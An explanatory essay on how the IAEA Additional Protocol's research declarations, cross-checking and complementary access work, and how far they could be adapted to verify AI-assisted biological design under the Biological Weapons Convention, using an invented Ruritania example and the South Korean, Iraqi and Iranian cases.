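| Comments | None | The institute would want to shield unpublished measurements during a visit |

Under Article 3, a state has 180 days after its protocol enters into force to send its first declaration, and then updates it by 15 May each year to cover the previous calendar year. For example, if Ruritania's protocol takes effect on 30 April 2001, its first declarations are due on 27 October. If nothing has changed at the next update, the state can write "No Change". If a project has stopped, the state reports it one last time.

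The first update on the reactor software shows why the Agency wants these reports every year. The Ruritanian researchers have found that existing data on how certain heavy isotopes react with neutrons are not good enough. Their sponsors have approved a side study that includes checking whether the team could get target materials if it had to make its own measurements. The main project now runs until 2006. The software project may lead to an experiment with radioactive samples, and the Agency learns of this while the researchers are still deciding whether they need one.

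Article 2.a.(x) requires a state to describe its general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research, once the relevant authorities have approved them. Ruritania reports that it may test its laser enrichment method at laboratory scale between 2003 and 2006, depending on the results of the current studies. If a planned project does not fit the state's existing nuclear programme, the IAEA wants an explanation.

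This article was also contentious. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Germany and Brazil wanted to delete it, and the drafters had dropped private companies' plans from it before Committee 24 met.

Governments plan high-containment laboratories, computing centres and large collections of biological data years in advance, so a biological version of the ten-year plan could cover these. It could also include an explanation when a defence ministry wants a facility or collection that does not fit its known programmes. It could leave out AI models, because a ten-year plan for them would be mostly guesswork.

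### Which fields survive the move to biology

A declaration of AI biodesign work can list the sponsor, the objective and the foreign partners in almost the same way as a nuclear declaration. Payment for the vaccine project appears in the ministry's budget whether the work is done in a laboratory or on computers, and the partner in Uratopia is as easy to name as a partner in nuclear research.

The objective matters more than it does in the nuclear entry, because the BWC defines a weapon by its purpose. It is also the easiest part of the entry to misdescribe. A project to make a viral protein more stable could have the same title and use the same software whether its sponsor wanted a vaccine or a hardier virus.

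The location is harder to report. The IAEA requires an address precise enough for it to see how close the work is to other declared places and, if necessary, to tell the state where inspectors want to go. Each location in a project needs its own entry, including those abroad. The vaccine project would need a second entry for the laboratory in Uratopia, which is reasonable. Read literally, the rule would also require one for every data centre that ran the model. The institute may not know which ones did, since a cloud company can move a job between buildings. A visit to any of them would also reveal very little about the project.

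The nuclear guidelines barely address this problem. Their example entry for Ruritania gives the address of the engineering school but not the location of the computer. Elsewhere, the guidelines treat computing services next to a nuclear site as part of the site if they are essential to its work, which makes sense only when the computer is nearby. For biodesign, an entry should give the address of the team responsible, the name of the computing provider, and the address of the laboratory that makes the molecules. An inspector would most want the laboratory's address, because that is where a design becomes a physical molecule.

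Project boundaries cause a different difficulty. Suppose the institute finishes its vaccine work in November and reports the project as complete. A second team can still use the adapted model on another virus the next day, and if the work takes only a week, perhaps nobody will think of it as a project. By contrast, a later use of reactor software is unlikely to surprise anyone who has read the first entry.

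One remedy is to give each adapted model its own entry and keep that entry open as long as anyone holds a copy. The reference column could link the model to its parent and to every project that uses it. Ruritania already uses the column similarly, to link its laser study to the building that houses it. This would work while the model stayed inside an institute that keeps good records, but not once the institute published it, because the institute could not list the people who downloaded it.

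The annual timetable suits slow work such as Ruritania's enrichment study, which lasts long enough to appear in several declarations. A biodesign project that starts in January and ends in March would first appear in a declaration due in May of the following year, more than a year after it finished. States may send new information at any time but are not required to do so for research.

The Protocol sets a faster schedule for exports of specified nuclear equipment, which states report every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. A biological agreement could use that timetable for a few events, such as adapting a model for a new family of viruses, and leave the rest to the annual report. Even 60 days is a long time for a project that runs for a week. Declarations would therefore mainly show which teams have the data, models and skills to do the work, since these change more slowly than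 the projects.

### How much biodesign the two tiers would reach

Nobody seems to have counted biodesign projects by funder, so it is unclear whether a duty modelled on Article 2.a.(i) would miss most of the field. It might, since none of the three systems discussed earlier (ESM3, Evo 2 and the Virtual Lab) came from a government laboratory.

It would probably cover more than that, because university biologists in many countries depend on government grants. Ruritania declares its reactor software under the firmer duty although private utilities share the cost, so a partial grant appears to be enough. Time on a public supercomputer might also count. Because the IAEA gives licensing as an example of state involvement, a government permit to work with a dangerous pathogen could mean that the laboratory stage of a company's project is covered, though probably not the earlier design work.

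Companies that pay for their own computing and never handle a listed pathogen would fall under the weaker duty, if either applied. How well that duty worked would depend less on the phrase "every reasonable effort" than on the law each government passed to carry it out. The American nuclear rules show that a state can impose a firm duty on private laboratories even when it owes the IAEA only a reasonable effort. Another state could send out a questionnaire, receive few answers, and argue that it had done what was reasonable.

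Developers who release their models openly are easier for a government to find, because they usually publish a paper and put their names on the download page. The search methods in the IAEA's guide would work well for them. A company that keeps its model secret is harder to find, and someone who downloads a model and runs it privately is nearly impossible to find. These private users matter because most of the high-performing tools that researchers rated as having high misuse potential are fully open source.

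The secretariat's abandoned third draft would suit biology better than the final text would. It required reports on all research into the most sensitive subjects, but on other research only if it had a state connection. Applying this to biology would require a short list of sensitive design work, and governments would need the power to demand reports from companies. Because of the Chemical Weapons Convention, many governments have already passed laws giving them this power over private chemical plants. The argument that governments lack authority over private research is therefore weaker than it was in 1996, but design teams are much harder to find than chemical plants.

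### Reporting duties on AI developers

The United States briefly had something close to a biodesign reporting rule. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to require reports from companies training models above set computation thresholds, including a separate one for biological models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns during training), and the results of safety tests.

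In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which already collected the nuclear research forms, proposed a rule that would have made developers report every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal statute has replaced the order. The bureau introduced the nuclear forms under an act of Congress and a treaty commitment, and they were still in force in August 2026, after four changes of president.

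In late 2026, the main legal duties on developers come from the European Union and some American states. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to notify the European Commission when training passes 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents to a state office.

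Neither law was written for biological models. ESM3 and Evo 2 fall below both thresholds, and neither is a general-purpose model in the ordinary sense. The EU law also exempts models developed only for scientific research and systems used only for defence. Both laws concern the model and the company that built it, so a regulator would not learn from them that a laboratory had adapted a model for work on a virus.

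A government could get the illustrative entry from the Defence Medical Institute without any of these laws, because the ministry that funds the institute can order it to report. Most governments would first need new legislation to get the same information from a private company.

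## How declarations are checked against other information

IAEA staff compare a state's research declaration with its other declarations and with information from other sources. In its 2004 guidelines, the IAEA gives procurement information and environmental samples as examples of such information. Its staff also read scientific publications and study satellite images.

Ruritania's entry on its laser enrichment study is short, but the Agency can check it against many other kinds of information. The entry refers to a building on a nuclear site, so the building should also appear in the state's description of that site. The laboratory-scale test that may follow should appear in the ten-year plan. If another country reports exporting enrichment equipment to Ruritania, the Agency can ask Ruritania to confirm that it arrived. The university scientists who invented the laser method have probably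 published papers about it. And if the study really uses no uranium, a cloth wiped across a laboratory bench should not pick any up.

Under Article 2.c, the Agency can ask a state to expand on or clarify anything it has declared, as long as the request is relevant to safeguards. The answer counts as a new declaration with its own number. If the Agency finds an inconsistency, or has a question about whether the information is correct and complete, it follows the consultation procedure in Article 4.d, which can lead to a visit. The procedure resembles the one inspectors already used for discrepancies in material accounts.

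If a state's annual update leaves out a project it declared earlier, the Agency assumes that the earlier entry is still valid.

### The annual evaluation

The Agency evaluates each state as a whole and reports its conclusions to the Board every year. If a state has a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the Agency can normally conclude only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If both are in force, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To draw that conclusion, it must find no sign that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities. Research declarations help mainly with the search for undeclared activities.

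Many states with a Protocol do not receive the broader conclusion. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the Agency drew the conclusion for 75 of them. The EU (2026) told the Board in June 2026 that the figure for 2025 was again 75, with evaluations still under way for another 63 states.

Ukraine's case shows how much depends on the material. The Agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some nuclear material that Ukraine had previously declared. They had found nothing that suggested a proliferation concern. Even a perfect research declaration would not have changed the result. (For several Iranian facilities, the Agency could draw no conclusion at all about previously declared material.)

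### What the material accounts add

The basic calculation in nuclear material accountancy is simple. An inspector takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the answer with a measurement of what is there at the end:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

The result should be zero, apart from measurement error, because uranium and plutonium atoms appear or disappear only through nuclear reactions and decay, which physicists can calculate. If the result differs from zero by more than measurement error can explain, either a record is wrong or some material is missing.

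A research declaration has no figure like this. If Ruritania described a centrifuge project falsely, no measurement would reveal it while the centrifuges ran empty. But the centrifuges would need uranium to produce material for a weapon, and taking it from declared stocks would leave a gap in the accounts. Otherwise, Ruritania would have to mine, convert or import uranium in secret, and handling uranium leaves particles that are hard to clean up. A measurement could therefore expose a false research declaration years later.

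The risk of detection is smaller for a government that has a secret supply of uranium and a site unknown to inspectors, as Iraq did, because the accounts cannot show a gap in material they never included. Even so, a few particles of nuclear material can disprove a declaration that a project uses none.

### South Korea's disclosure in 2004

South Korea's safeguards agreement dates from 1975. The country signed an Additional Protocol in June 1999, and the Protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004, so its first declaration was due in mid-August. On 23 August, in connection with that declaration, the government told the Agency that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000.

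Director General Mohamed ElBaradei gave the details that November in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The scientists had used lasers finely tuned to act on the uranium-235 atoms in a hot uranium vapour, so that the equipment could separate them from the rest. They started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal, which contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and produced 200 mg of enriched uranium. The enrichment averaged 10.2% and reached 77% at its highest, compared with the 90% or so that weapons designers usually want.

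All the enriched uranium together would have made a cube about two millimetres across. The Agency checked the reported enrichment levels with a computer model of the apparatus, and its preliminary samples of the product also showed an average of about 10%.

The work was part of a larger project that used the same technique on non-nuclear elements such as gadolinium and thallium. The Agency had published its guidelines, with the very similar example from Ruritania, three months earlier.

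The Agency asked to visit the institute's laser centre in Daejeon in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. After the Protocol took effect, the government let inspectors visit in March 2004 but said they could not take environmental samples until it had submitted its declaration. It still maintained that the laser enrichment programme involved no nuclear material.

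The August disclosure led to three rounds of inspections, and by November the Agency knew of four kinds of unreported work:

| Work | When | How the Agency learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment of uranium | 2000 | South Korea disclosed it with its first declaration |
| Making uranium metal | Mainly the 1980s | South Korea declared some of the work in August 2004, and inspectors uncovered more |
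| Separating plutonium | 1982 | Inspectors found particles in samples in 1997; South Korea acknowledged the experiment in March 2004 |
| Chemical enrichment of uranium | 1979–81 | The Agency asked about open-source information, and South Korea reported the work in October 2004 |

The declaration process deserves some credit for the laser disclosure. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the research institute told the science ministry about the experiment only in late June 2004, more than four years after it took place and less than two months before the declaration was due. Having to sign a declaration gives a ministry reason to ask its laboratories what they have been doing, and gives them reason to answer.

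But the institute was under other pressure too. The Agency had been asking about the laser centre for a year and a half, and the government had already said that sampling could begin after the declaration. Anyone at the institute who knew about the uranium could expect inspectors to take swabs within months. ElBaradei did not say what prompted the institute to come forward, but most likely the declaration determined when it did so, and the prospect of sampling made it dangerous to stay silent.

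Under the 1975 safeguards agreement, South Korea should have reported the uranium when its scientists used it, along with the design of the place where they worked with it. The research clause did not require South Korea to report the experiments, since it covers only work without nuclear material. The case is good evidence that preparing a declaration can reveal old violations, but much weaker evidence that the Agency can catch a state lying about research with no uranium to find.

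No imbalance in the accounts revealed the work either. The uranium for the laser experiments came from about 154 kg of metal that South Korea had made without reporting it. In the plutonium case, South Korea filed false entries. Its inventory for 31 May 1982 listed a small fuel assembly as inside a research reactor in Seoul, although scientists had dissolved it that April and May. In 1983 South Korea wrote off the assembly as discarded and never irradiated.

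Those entries went unchallenged until November 1997, when the Agency found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the site. Sampling of this kind was new, so the Agency treated the result with caution. It raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. Later samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment the following March, more than six years after the Agency first found the particles.

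South Korea said it had dismantled its three uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the Agency could not confirm how much metal the laboratories had made. Inspectors verified the 133 kg that remained, but the production total of 154 kg came from South Korean records.

ElBaradei concluded that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued, but he called the failure to report such work "a matter of serious concern". The Board shared this concern, according to the conclusion of its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, which the IAEA (2004) published on 26 November. It closed its discussion without referring South Korea to the UN Security Council.

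Some observers thought this too lenient. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) calls the outcome "what amounted to a free pass" and reports that South Korean officials pressed ElBaradei not to disclose the enrichment to the Board. If they did, they failed, because his report gives both the average enrichment and the 77% peak. The criticism of the Board's decision is harder to dismiss, because the experiments had gone on, with interruptions, for about two decades and used methods that matter for weapons. A state considering a late confession would probably find the outcome reassuring, which may be useful for a system that depends on declarations.

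### What could be compared in biology

No treaty body checks biological declarations against other information in this way, but researchers have looked at which sources one could use. Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) list dozens in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. They want something more informative than today's CBMs but short of full verification, which they do not necessarily consider feasible.

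The imaginary vaccine project at Ruritania's Defence Medical Institute, with its 60 designs for a cold virus protein, is a convenient test.

Publications and patents are the cheapest source. Scientists publish because they want credit for their work. Stiefel and colleagues suggest using software to search the literature for unusual collaborations or for research that does not fit an institution's stated aims. Papers from the institute on heat-stable proteins would support the entry. An absence of papers would mean little, because defence laboratories often have ordinary reasons not to publish. Model repositories have a similar limit. A download page shows who released a model and often which earlier model they started from, but not what people did with it afterwards.

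Procurement is more informative when someone buys something unusual in bulk. Customs agencies use a common set of product codes, including one for the nutrient media used to grow microbes, and the UN publishes trade figures based on them. But the figures are national totals that do not identify the buyer, and many of the categories are broad. Ruritania's imports of growth media would include orders from its hospitals, breweries and universities. The vaccine project would barely affect the total, and its design stage would not affect it at all.

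Computing records would be more direct evidence of the design work. Many laboratories use AI models on a provider's servers, and the provider's logs may contain the sequences a user entered and the time of each request. With access to those logs, an analyst could see whether the institute had worked on cold viruses or something else. But the institute in this example downloaded its model. If it ran the model on its own computers, it would hold the only logs and could delete them. If it rented computers from a cloud company, the billing records would show how much computing it used but not which protein it was designing.

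Orders for synthetic DNA may be the best source, because both the supplier and the customer have a record of them. If the institute declares 60 designs and its supplier reports 60 genes for variants of a cold virus protein, the two accounts match. If the supplier also reports 12 genes from a different virus, those orders would need explaining. Stiefel and colleagues warn that suppliers do not normally share this information and that getting it would be difficult. A laboratory that makes its own DNA would not appear in a supplier's records.

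Someone must later make and test the proteins, which may leave genetic traces in the laboratory's waste water and on its surfaces. Modern sequencing can read all the genetic material in a sample without a list of what to look for. Collecting the sample would usually require a visit, and interpreting it would be harder than in the nuclear case. Uranium in a laboratory that claims to use none contradicts the declaration, whereas cold virus genes would be expected in a laboratory that works on cold viruses.

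### What people have tried

Software for this kind of analysis is more developed in related fields than in the BWC. Drug manufacturers already use AI to detect anomalies in production, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. When laboratory software records who withdraws a sample and when, a model trained on those records can flag unusual patterns for someone to examine. A South Korean agency uses AI to help classify large numbers of nuclear items for export control.

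Smith and colleagues describe the use of these approaches for BWC verification as "largely conceptual". As of March 2026, states had not used AI tools even to support their CBM reports. Smith and colleagues suggest that a government could start by checking its own reports for mistakes, such as a laboratory that appears one year and is missing the next.

In a related task, publicly available language models often gave exporters wrong answers about whether a product needed an export licence, because control lists contain several layers of conditions and exceptions. Newer models may well do better, but they cannot supply missing data, and many of the sources proposed for BWC verification are incomplete and easy to misread without context.

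The declarations are also incomplete. Smith and colleagues report that only 60 of the 189 BWC members filed a CBM report every year from 2020, while 35 had never filed one by mid-2025. They attribute most of the gaps to a lack of staff and administrative capacity, which would make a missing report a poor warning sign.

Regular reporting is not a reliable sign of good behaviour. Stiefel and colleagues name nine countries that have reported every year since 1987, including Russia. Russia's earliest reports came from the Soviet government, which was running a large secret biological weapons programme at the time.

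Stiefel and colleagues recommend a pilot project outside government. Experts would first identify which public sources, such as publications, trade data or satellite images, provide useful information, and then test whether machine learning can separate ordinary research from suspicious activity. Stiefel and colleagues say the method still needs testing and validation, and they do not yet offer evidence that it works.

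### Why a biological account does not balance

None of these sources would let an inspector do a calculation like the one for uranium, because the quantities involved are not conserved. Some bacteria can double every half hour under good conditions, so one cell can become more than a billion in 15 hours. A laboratory could remove a trace from a culture and grow as much as it wanted elsewhere without visibly changing the declared stock. Once a technician sterilises a culture, nobody can measure how many living cells it contained. A gap in the records might therefore reflect theft, routine cleaning or a bad estimate.

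Files are even less suited to accounting. If someone copies the institute's adapted model to another computer, the institute's opening and closing stocks are both one model, so the calculation gives zero.

Computing time is one finite input to biodesign. A chip can run for only 24 hours a day, so a data centre could in principle account for all of its computing time, and an inspector could look for missing hours. That might help with very large training runs. But the account would cover only the machines that inspectors knew about, and adapting or running a protein model can take few enough machines to escape notice. What was calculated also matters more than how long it took. Ten missing hours on a computer could be a student's coursework, whereas ten kilograms of missing plutonium is alarming whatever the explanation.

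Growth media are also consumed, and they provide the closest historical parallel to a failed material balance. In 1995, UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with documents showing that Iraq had imported more growth media than its civilian needs could explain. Stiefel and colleagues note that the documents alone did not prove Iraq had a weapons programme, but the pressure they created helped bring about an admission.

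### Whether many weak sources can replace a strong one

Iraq is also the best evidence for the view that biology can do without a material balance. On this view, a weapons programme needs staff, money, equipment, buildings and secrecy, and it cannot easily hide them all. Each clue may have an innocent explanation, but an analyst who combines enough of them can still find the programme. Stiefel and colleagues argue similarly that a government can give a legitimate purpose for its research, but if the activity repeatedly fails to match that purpose, analysts may eventually be able to infer its intent.

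The argument is sound in principle, but it requires many independent clues. Suppose, for illustration, that one laboratory in 10,000 is working on weapons, and that each clue is three times as common in weapons work as in ordinary research. If five independent clues are all found at one laboratory, the odds that it is working on weapons rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. The chance is still only about 2%, because so few laboratories are working on weapons. Ten independent clues would raise the odds by a factor of 59,049 and the chance to about 86%.

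The difficulty is that the clues are not independent. A real vaccine project against a dangerous virus might have military funding, a high-containment laboratory, large DNA orders, experts in protein design and few publications. Because these clues tend to appear together for innocent reasons, ten of them may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Nobody knows how strong each clue is as evidence, either. The known biological weapons programmes are few, and they predate modern protein models, so a machine-learning system would have almost no confirmed cases to learn from.

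Stiefel and colleagues propose establishing a baseline of normal research and looking for departures from it. They accept that an anomaly would justify further investigation, not an accusation. In AI biodesign, the baseline would keep changing. A laboratory that starts ordering hundreds of unfamiliar genes may simply have begun using a new model. Anomalies are easier to look for in established pharmaceutical production, which changes more slowly.

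The inspectors in Iraq also had advantages that a normal treaty would not provide. They had powers from the Security Council, and Stiefel and colleagues report that whistleblowers played a key part in exposing the programme. Even so, Iraq did not admit to the programme until four years after the Gulf War. The inspectors were also looking for large-scale production, which needs growth media in bulk, whereas a design team can do its work before anyone buys growth media.

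Weak sources could plausibly help expose a programme that had reached production, especially if an insider talked. They would be much less likely to reveal a small group designing proteins on its own computers. A laboratory that builds and tests a few designs falls between these cases. Its DNA orders might prompt a useful question if suppliers agreed to share them.

A finding that a biological declaration was "consistent" would have to be narrow. Suppose an institute's publications, computing bills and DNA orders all matched its entry. An analyst could reasonably say that the declared project appeared to exist, that it was about the declared size, and that nothing in the available records contradicted its stated purpose. But the records could not show that the institute had never used the same model on another virus. The IAEA's narrower conclusion, which covers only declared material, still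 rests on measurements of that material, whereas the biological finding would rest mostly on records that the institute and its suppliers had created for their own purposes.

An inconsistency would be more useful because it would give someone a specific question to ask. If the supplier's records showed 12 genes that the institute had not mentioned, the institute might answer that they were controls for an experiment. That could easily be true, and the way to check would be to visit the laboratory.

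## Complementary access and what inspectors could examine

If the IAEA cannot explain something in a research declaration without a visit, it can ask to send inspectors. Articles 4 to 7 of the Additional Protocol set the terms for these visits. Inspectors have much less freedom at a university laboratory than on a nuclear site, and their permitted activities are far better suited to examining machinery and uranium than software.

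### From a question to a visit

Inspectors cannot visit the imaginary University of Ruritania's engineering school just to check its entry for reactor software, because Article 4.a of the IAEA's model text bars them from verifying declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Since the school is not on a nuclear site, the Agency can seek access under Article 4.a.(ii) only if it has a question about whether Ruritania's information is correct and complete, or has found an inconsistency in it. A conference talk in which the researchers describe a test rig that the entry leaves out would probably be enough.

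Before asking for access, the Agency normally gives the state a chance to clear the matter up, and a letter from the university may well be enough. Article 4.d lets the Agency request access first only if it considers that the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, it may not draw any conclusion until the state has had an opportunity to respond.

If the letter does not settle the question, the Agency gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what the inspectors intend to do. The inspectors come during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. State officials may accompany them but not slow them down. A day's notice is realistic only because the inspectors already have permission to enter the country. The state has three months to object to any inspector the Agency's Board approves. If it does not, it must issue the inspector a visa that lasts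 at least a year.

Ruritania must let the inspectors in. If it is unable to, it must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the Agency by other means. Article 5.b does not define those means, which might be documents, photographs or a meeting somewhere else. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) says that denying or restricting access that the Agency has a right to can count as an anomaly, which can prevent the Agency from drawing a conclusion about the state. The Agency must tell the state what it did within 60 days of a visit. If a question prompted the visit, the Agency must also report the result within 30 days of establishing it.

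The rules for access are looser on a nuclear site. Ruritania's laser enrichment study is in a building on such a site, so inspectors could visit the laboratory even if they had no question about its entry in the declaration. They choose such places "on a selective basis", to assure themselves that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If they are already on the site for a routine inspection, they can ask to see the laboratory at two hours' notice.

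The Agency can also ask to visit a place the state has not declared, but it must begin by taking environmental samples there.

| | Declared research on a nuclear site | Declared research elsewhere | A place the state has not declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for a visit | Selective checks for undeclared material and activities | A question or inconsistency | A question or inconsistency |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours; two hours or less if combined with an inspection or design check on the site | 24 hours | 24 hours |
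| If the state cannot give access | No alternative in the text | Every reasonable effort through other means | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or through other means |
| Permitted activities | Looking, environmental samples, radiation detectors, seals | Looking, environmental samples, radiation detectors, production and shipping records | Environmental samples; then looking and radiation detectors if the samples leave the question open |
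| Adding a new method | The Board agrees, after consultation with the state | The Board agrees, after consultation with the state | The state itself must agree |

It is hard to say how often declared research leads to a visit. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other places that use nuclear material. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 at more than 1,400, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language elbalad.news article on the Agency's annual report. Neither total separates complementary access from ordinary inspections or shows how many visits were to research laboratories.

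### How states bargained over access

The Agency's secretariat first proposed a Protocol that listed the places inspectors could visit and, with few exceptions, let them go for any reason. Egypt, Japan and Brazil wanted to allow visits only to resolve questions and inconsistencies. As Rosenthal and colleagues recount, Australia and several others replied that inspectors also needed to confirm that a state's declared programme was consistent with the nuclear material it held or could produce. The United States wanted largely unrestricted access on nuclear sites, where a state could conduct secret work among declared buildings, as Iraq had done.

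In October 1996 the chairman of the negotiating committee suggested a compromise. Inspectors could look for undeclared activities at places that held nuclear material without first having a question, but they would need one to look anywhere else. Rosenthal and colleagues think this won broad support partly because governments already regulated places with nuclear material, while most other places were private.

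If a biological agreement copied this compromise, every biodesign team would fall on the restricted side of the line, since none of them holds nuclear material or anything equivalent. Inspectors would need a specific doubt before they could look around any site. A biological agreement would therefore need a different dividing line. It could plausibly be drawn at high-containment laboratories, because governments generally license and inspect them already.

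Japan and Germany supplied the ban on "mechanistic" and "systematic" verification, although some delegations could not distinguish between the two words. Neither the text nor the record defines them. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that inspectors should not check research entries the way they check material accounts, where they verify enough items to reach a statistically sound conclusion about every balance. The secretariat had not planned to check research entries that way anyway, because most of the new information was descriptive.

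In December 1995 Brazil told the Board that only a "significant" inconsistency should justify a visit. The committee did not accept this, because a state could have blocked inspectors by arguing that the inconsistency was too small. Other states tried and failed to limit questions to whether a declaration was correct, leaving out whether it was complete. That limit would have made it harder to ask about work that a state had omitted.

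The secretariat therefore decides whether a question exists. It should consult the state as far as practical, but it does not need the state's agreement and may rely on any information it has. The secretariat offered governments that feared harassment only a reminder that the Board controls the secretariat's budget and can give the Director General orders.

Some states also wanted more time to prepare. Egypt proposed at least 48 hours' notice for every visit, and Syria and Saudi Arabia later mentioned 72. Argentina pointed out that a government might need more than a day to arrange entry to private property. The chairman refused to reopen the 24-hour rule, which already applied to some inspections under the older agreements. Access within a site could be much faster. When inspectors in field trials asked at short notice to see another part of a site they were already visiting, they got in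 within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

### What inspectors may do when they arrive

At a declared research laboratory outside a nuclear site, Article 6.c allows inspectors to look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records relevant to safeguards. These tools are powerful in a centrifuge workshop, where inspectors can see whether the machines match the description and shipping records may show who received the rotors. Swabs can show whether uranium has been there, because the Agency's laboratories can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

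Swab samples from Iran proved that uranium had been present at undeclared places but could not show how it got there. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that in 2019 it had identified questions about possible undeclared material and activities in Iran and had asked for answers under Article 4.d, among other provisions. Inspectors then visited three of four undeclared places, one in 2019 and two in 2020, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. The Director General reported that the Agency had been seeking explanations ever since.

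The same tools would reveal little about the reactor software. The engineering school's computers would look like any others, and a program leaves no particles to sample. Production and shipping records might show that the school had bought a computer, but inspectors would need to know what the program calculates. None of the listed activities clearly gives them a right to run it or read its code.

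Article 6 also allows "other objective measures" if the Agency has shown them to be technically feasible, the Board has agreed to their use and the Agency has consulted the state. Algeria, Egypt, Belgium and others had wanted each state to approve new methods itself. Germany thought it unacceptable for the Agency to use a method in some countries but not others, so it proposed Board approval instead. The United States opposed Board approval too, because the Board had approved new techniques only twice under the older agreements. It accepted the proposal once the committee understood "agreed" to mean that the Board had reviewed a method and not objected.

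This leaves a way to add computer-based methods without amending the Protocol. The Agency could ask the Board to accept, for example, a standard procedure for testing a program on known inputs. The Agency would have to consult the state, but the state could not veto the method. A biological agreement could copy this arrangement if it had a body like the Board. It would probably need the arrangement soon, because ways of examining AI models change quickly.

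Interviews are another gap. Inspectors can talk to the people who show them around, but Article 6 does not list interviews among the permitted activities, and a state's officials have the right to be present throughout a visit. This matters less for equipment, because inspectors can examine a centrifuge without its designer, than for a biodesign project, whose purpose may be clear only from talking to the people who worked on it.

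### Managed access when the evidence is on a screen

Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access on three grounds: to stop the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. Germany also wanted to cover "classified" information. The Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it liked as classified, and the committee left the term out. It also dropped "national security", which Australia thought too open to interpretation.

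The state decides which of its information is commercially sensitive, but the Agency decides which activities it needs to answer its question. Greece asked the committee to write the second point into the text. The chairman said this was unnecessary because everyone understood it.

A state may say in its declaration where it expects to want managed access. In the invented vaccine entry, the Defence Medical Institute did this by asking to shield its unpublished measurements. South Africa thought it impractical to keep such information up to date for every building, but the secretariat reported that states had done so easily in field trials. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record on how the two sides should agree on arrangements within 24 hours if the state has not raised the matter beforehand.

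The US State Department described some possible measures in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an analysis it prepared for the Senate. Staff could remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, including computers, and log off computer systems. They could limit samples to what the visit requires and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the location. (As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States can also exclude activities of direct national security significance altogether, an option that states without nuclear weapons do not have.)

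Covering the computers is sensible when inspectors are checking a room for uranium, because it doesn't affect swab samples. In a biodesign institute, much of the evidence would be on the computers, so managed access would have to let inspectors use them to answer narrow questions without taking their contents away. For instance, the institute could run its model in front of the inspectors on test proteins they had brought and show only the scores.

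The need to stop dangerous information from spreading applies strongly to biology. A model adapted for a dangerous virus, or the measurements used to adapt it, might help someone else's weapons programme, so letting an inspector take a copy away would itself be a risk. Germany made the same argument in 1996 about centrifuge designs, which it and three partners had kept classified since the late 1950s.

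### A paper that does not fit the declaration

Suppose Ruritania has joined a biological agreement with rules like those in Articles 4 to 7, and an inspectorate exists to apply them. Ruritania's Defence Medical Institute has declared its cold virus vaccine project. A year later, its scientists and their partners at the University of Uratopia, who make and test the proteins, publish a paper on the results. According to the paper, they adapted the model with measurements from two viruses and tested 72 proteins.

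The declaration mentions one virus and 60 designs. That is an inconsistency, and under the nuclear rule nobody has to decide whether it is significant. The inspectorate writes to Ruritania. The institute replies that the second virus is a harmless relative of the first, that institute scientists had measured the second virus's proteins in an earlier project, and that the 12 extra proteins were controls.

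The inspectorate could ask for the earlier project's title and dates, a list of the data used for the model, and the order for the 12 genes. If these agreed with one another and with the paper, Ruritania would correct its entry and inspectors would not need to visit. Most such questions would probably be resolved this way, since scientists often change their plans and forget to tell the person who fills in the forms.

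But suppose the earlier project is missing from Ruritania's declarations and the institute cannot say when it ended. The inspectorate asks for access to the institute. The university laboratory is in Uratopia, so inspectors would need to make a separate request under that country's own agreement.

A day's notice leaves little time to dismantle a centrifuge, but an institute can copy, move or delete files in minutes. The institute might also have deleted old training files just to save space. A biological agreement could reduce this problem by requiring institutes to keep certain records for a fixed period and to preserve everything relevant once a question arrives.

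Inspectors would naturally start with the training records, which show which model the institute began with, which data it used and what settings it chose, and may include versions of the model saved during training. Because adapting a model is a small job, inspectors could ask the institute to repeat it while they watched. The new copy would not match the old one exactly, since chips can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, but a close match would still be good evidence that the declared model came from the declared data.

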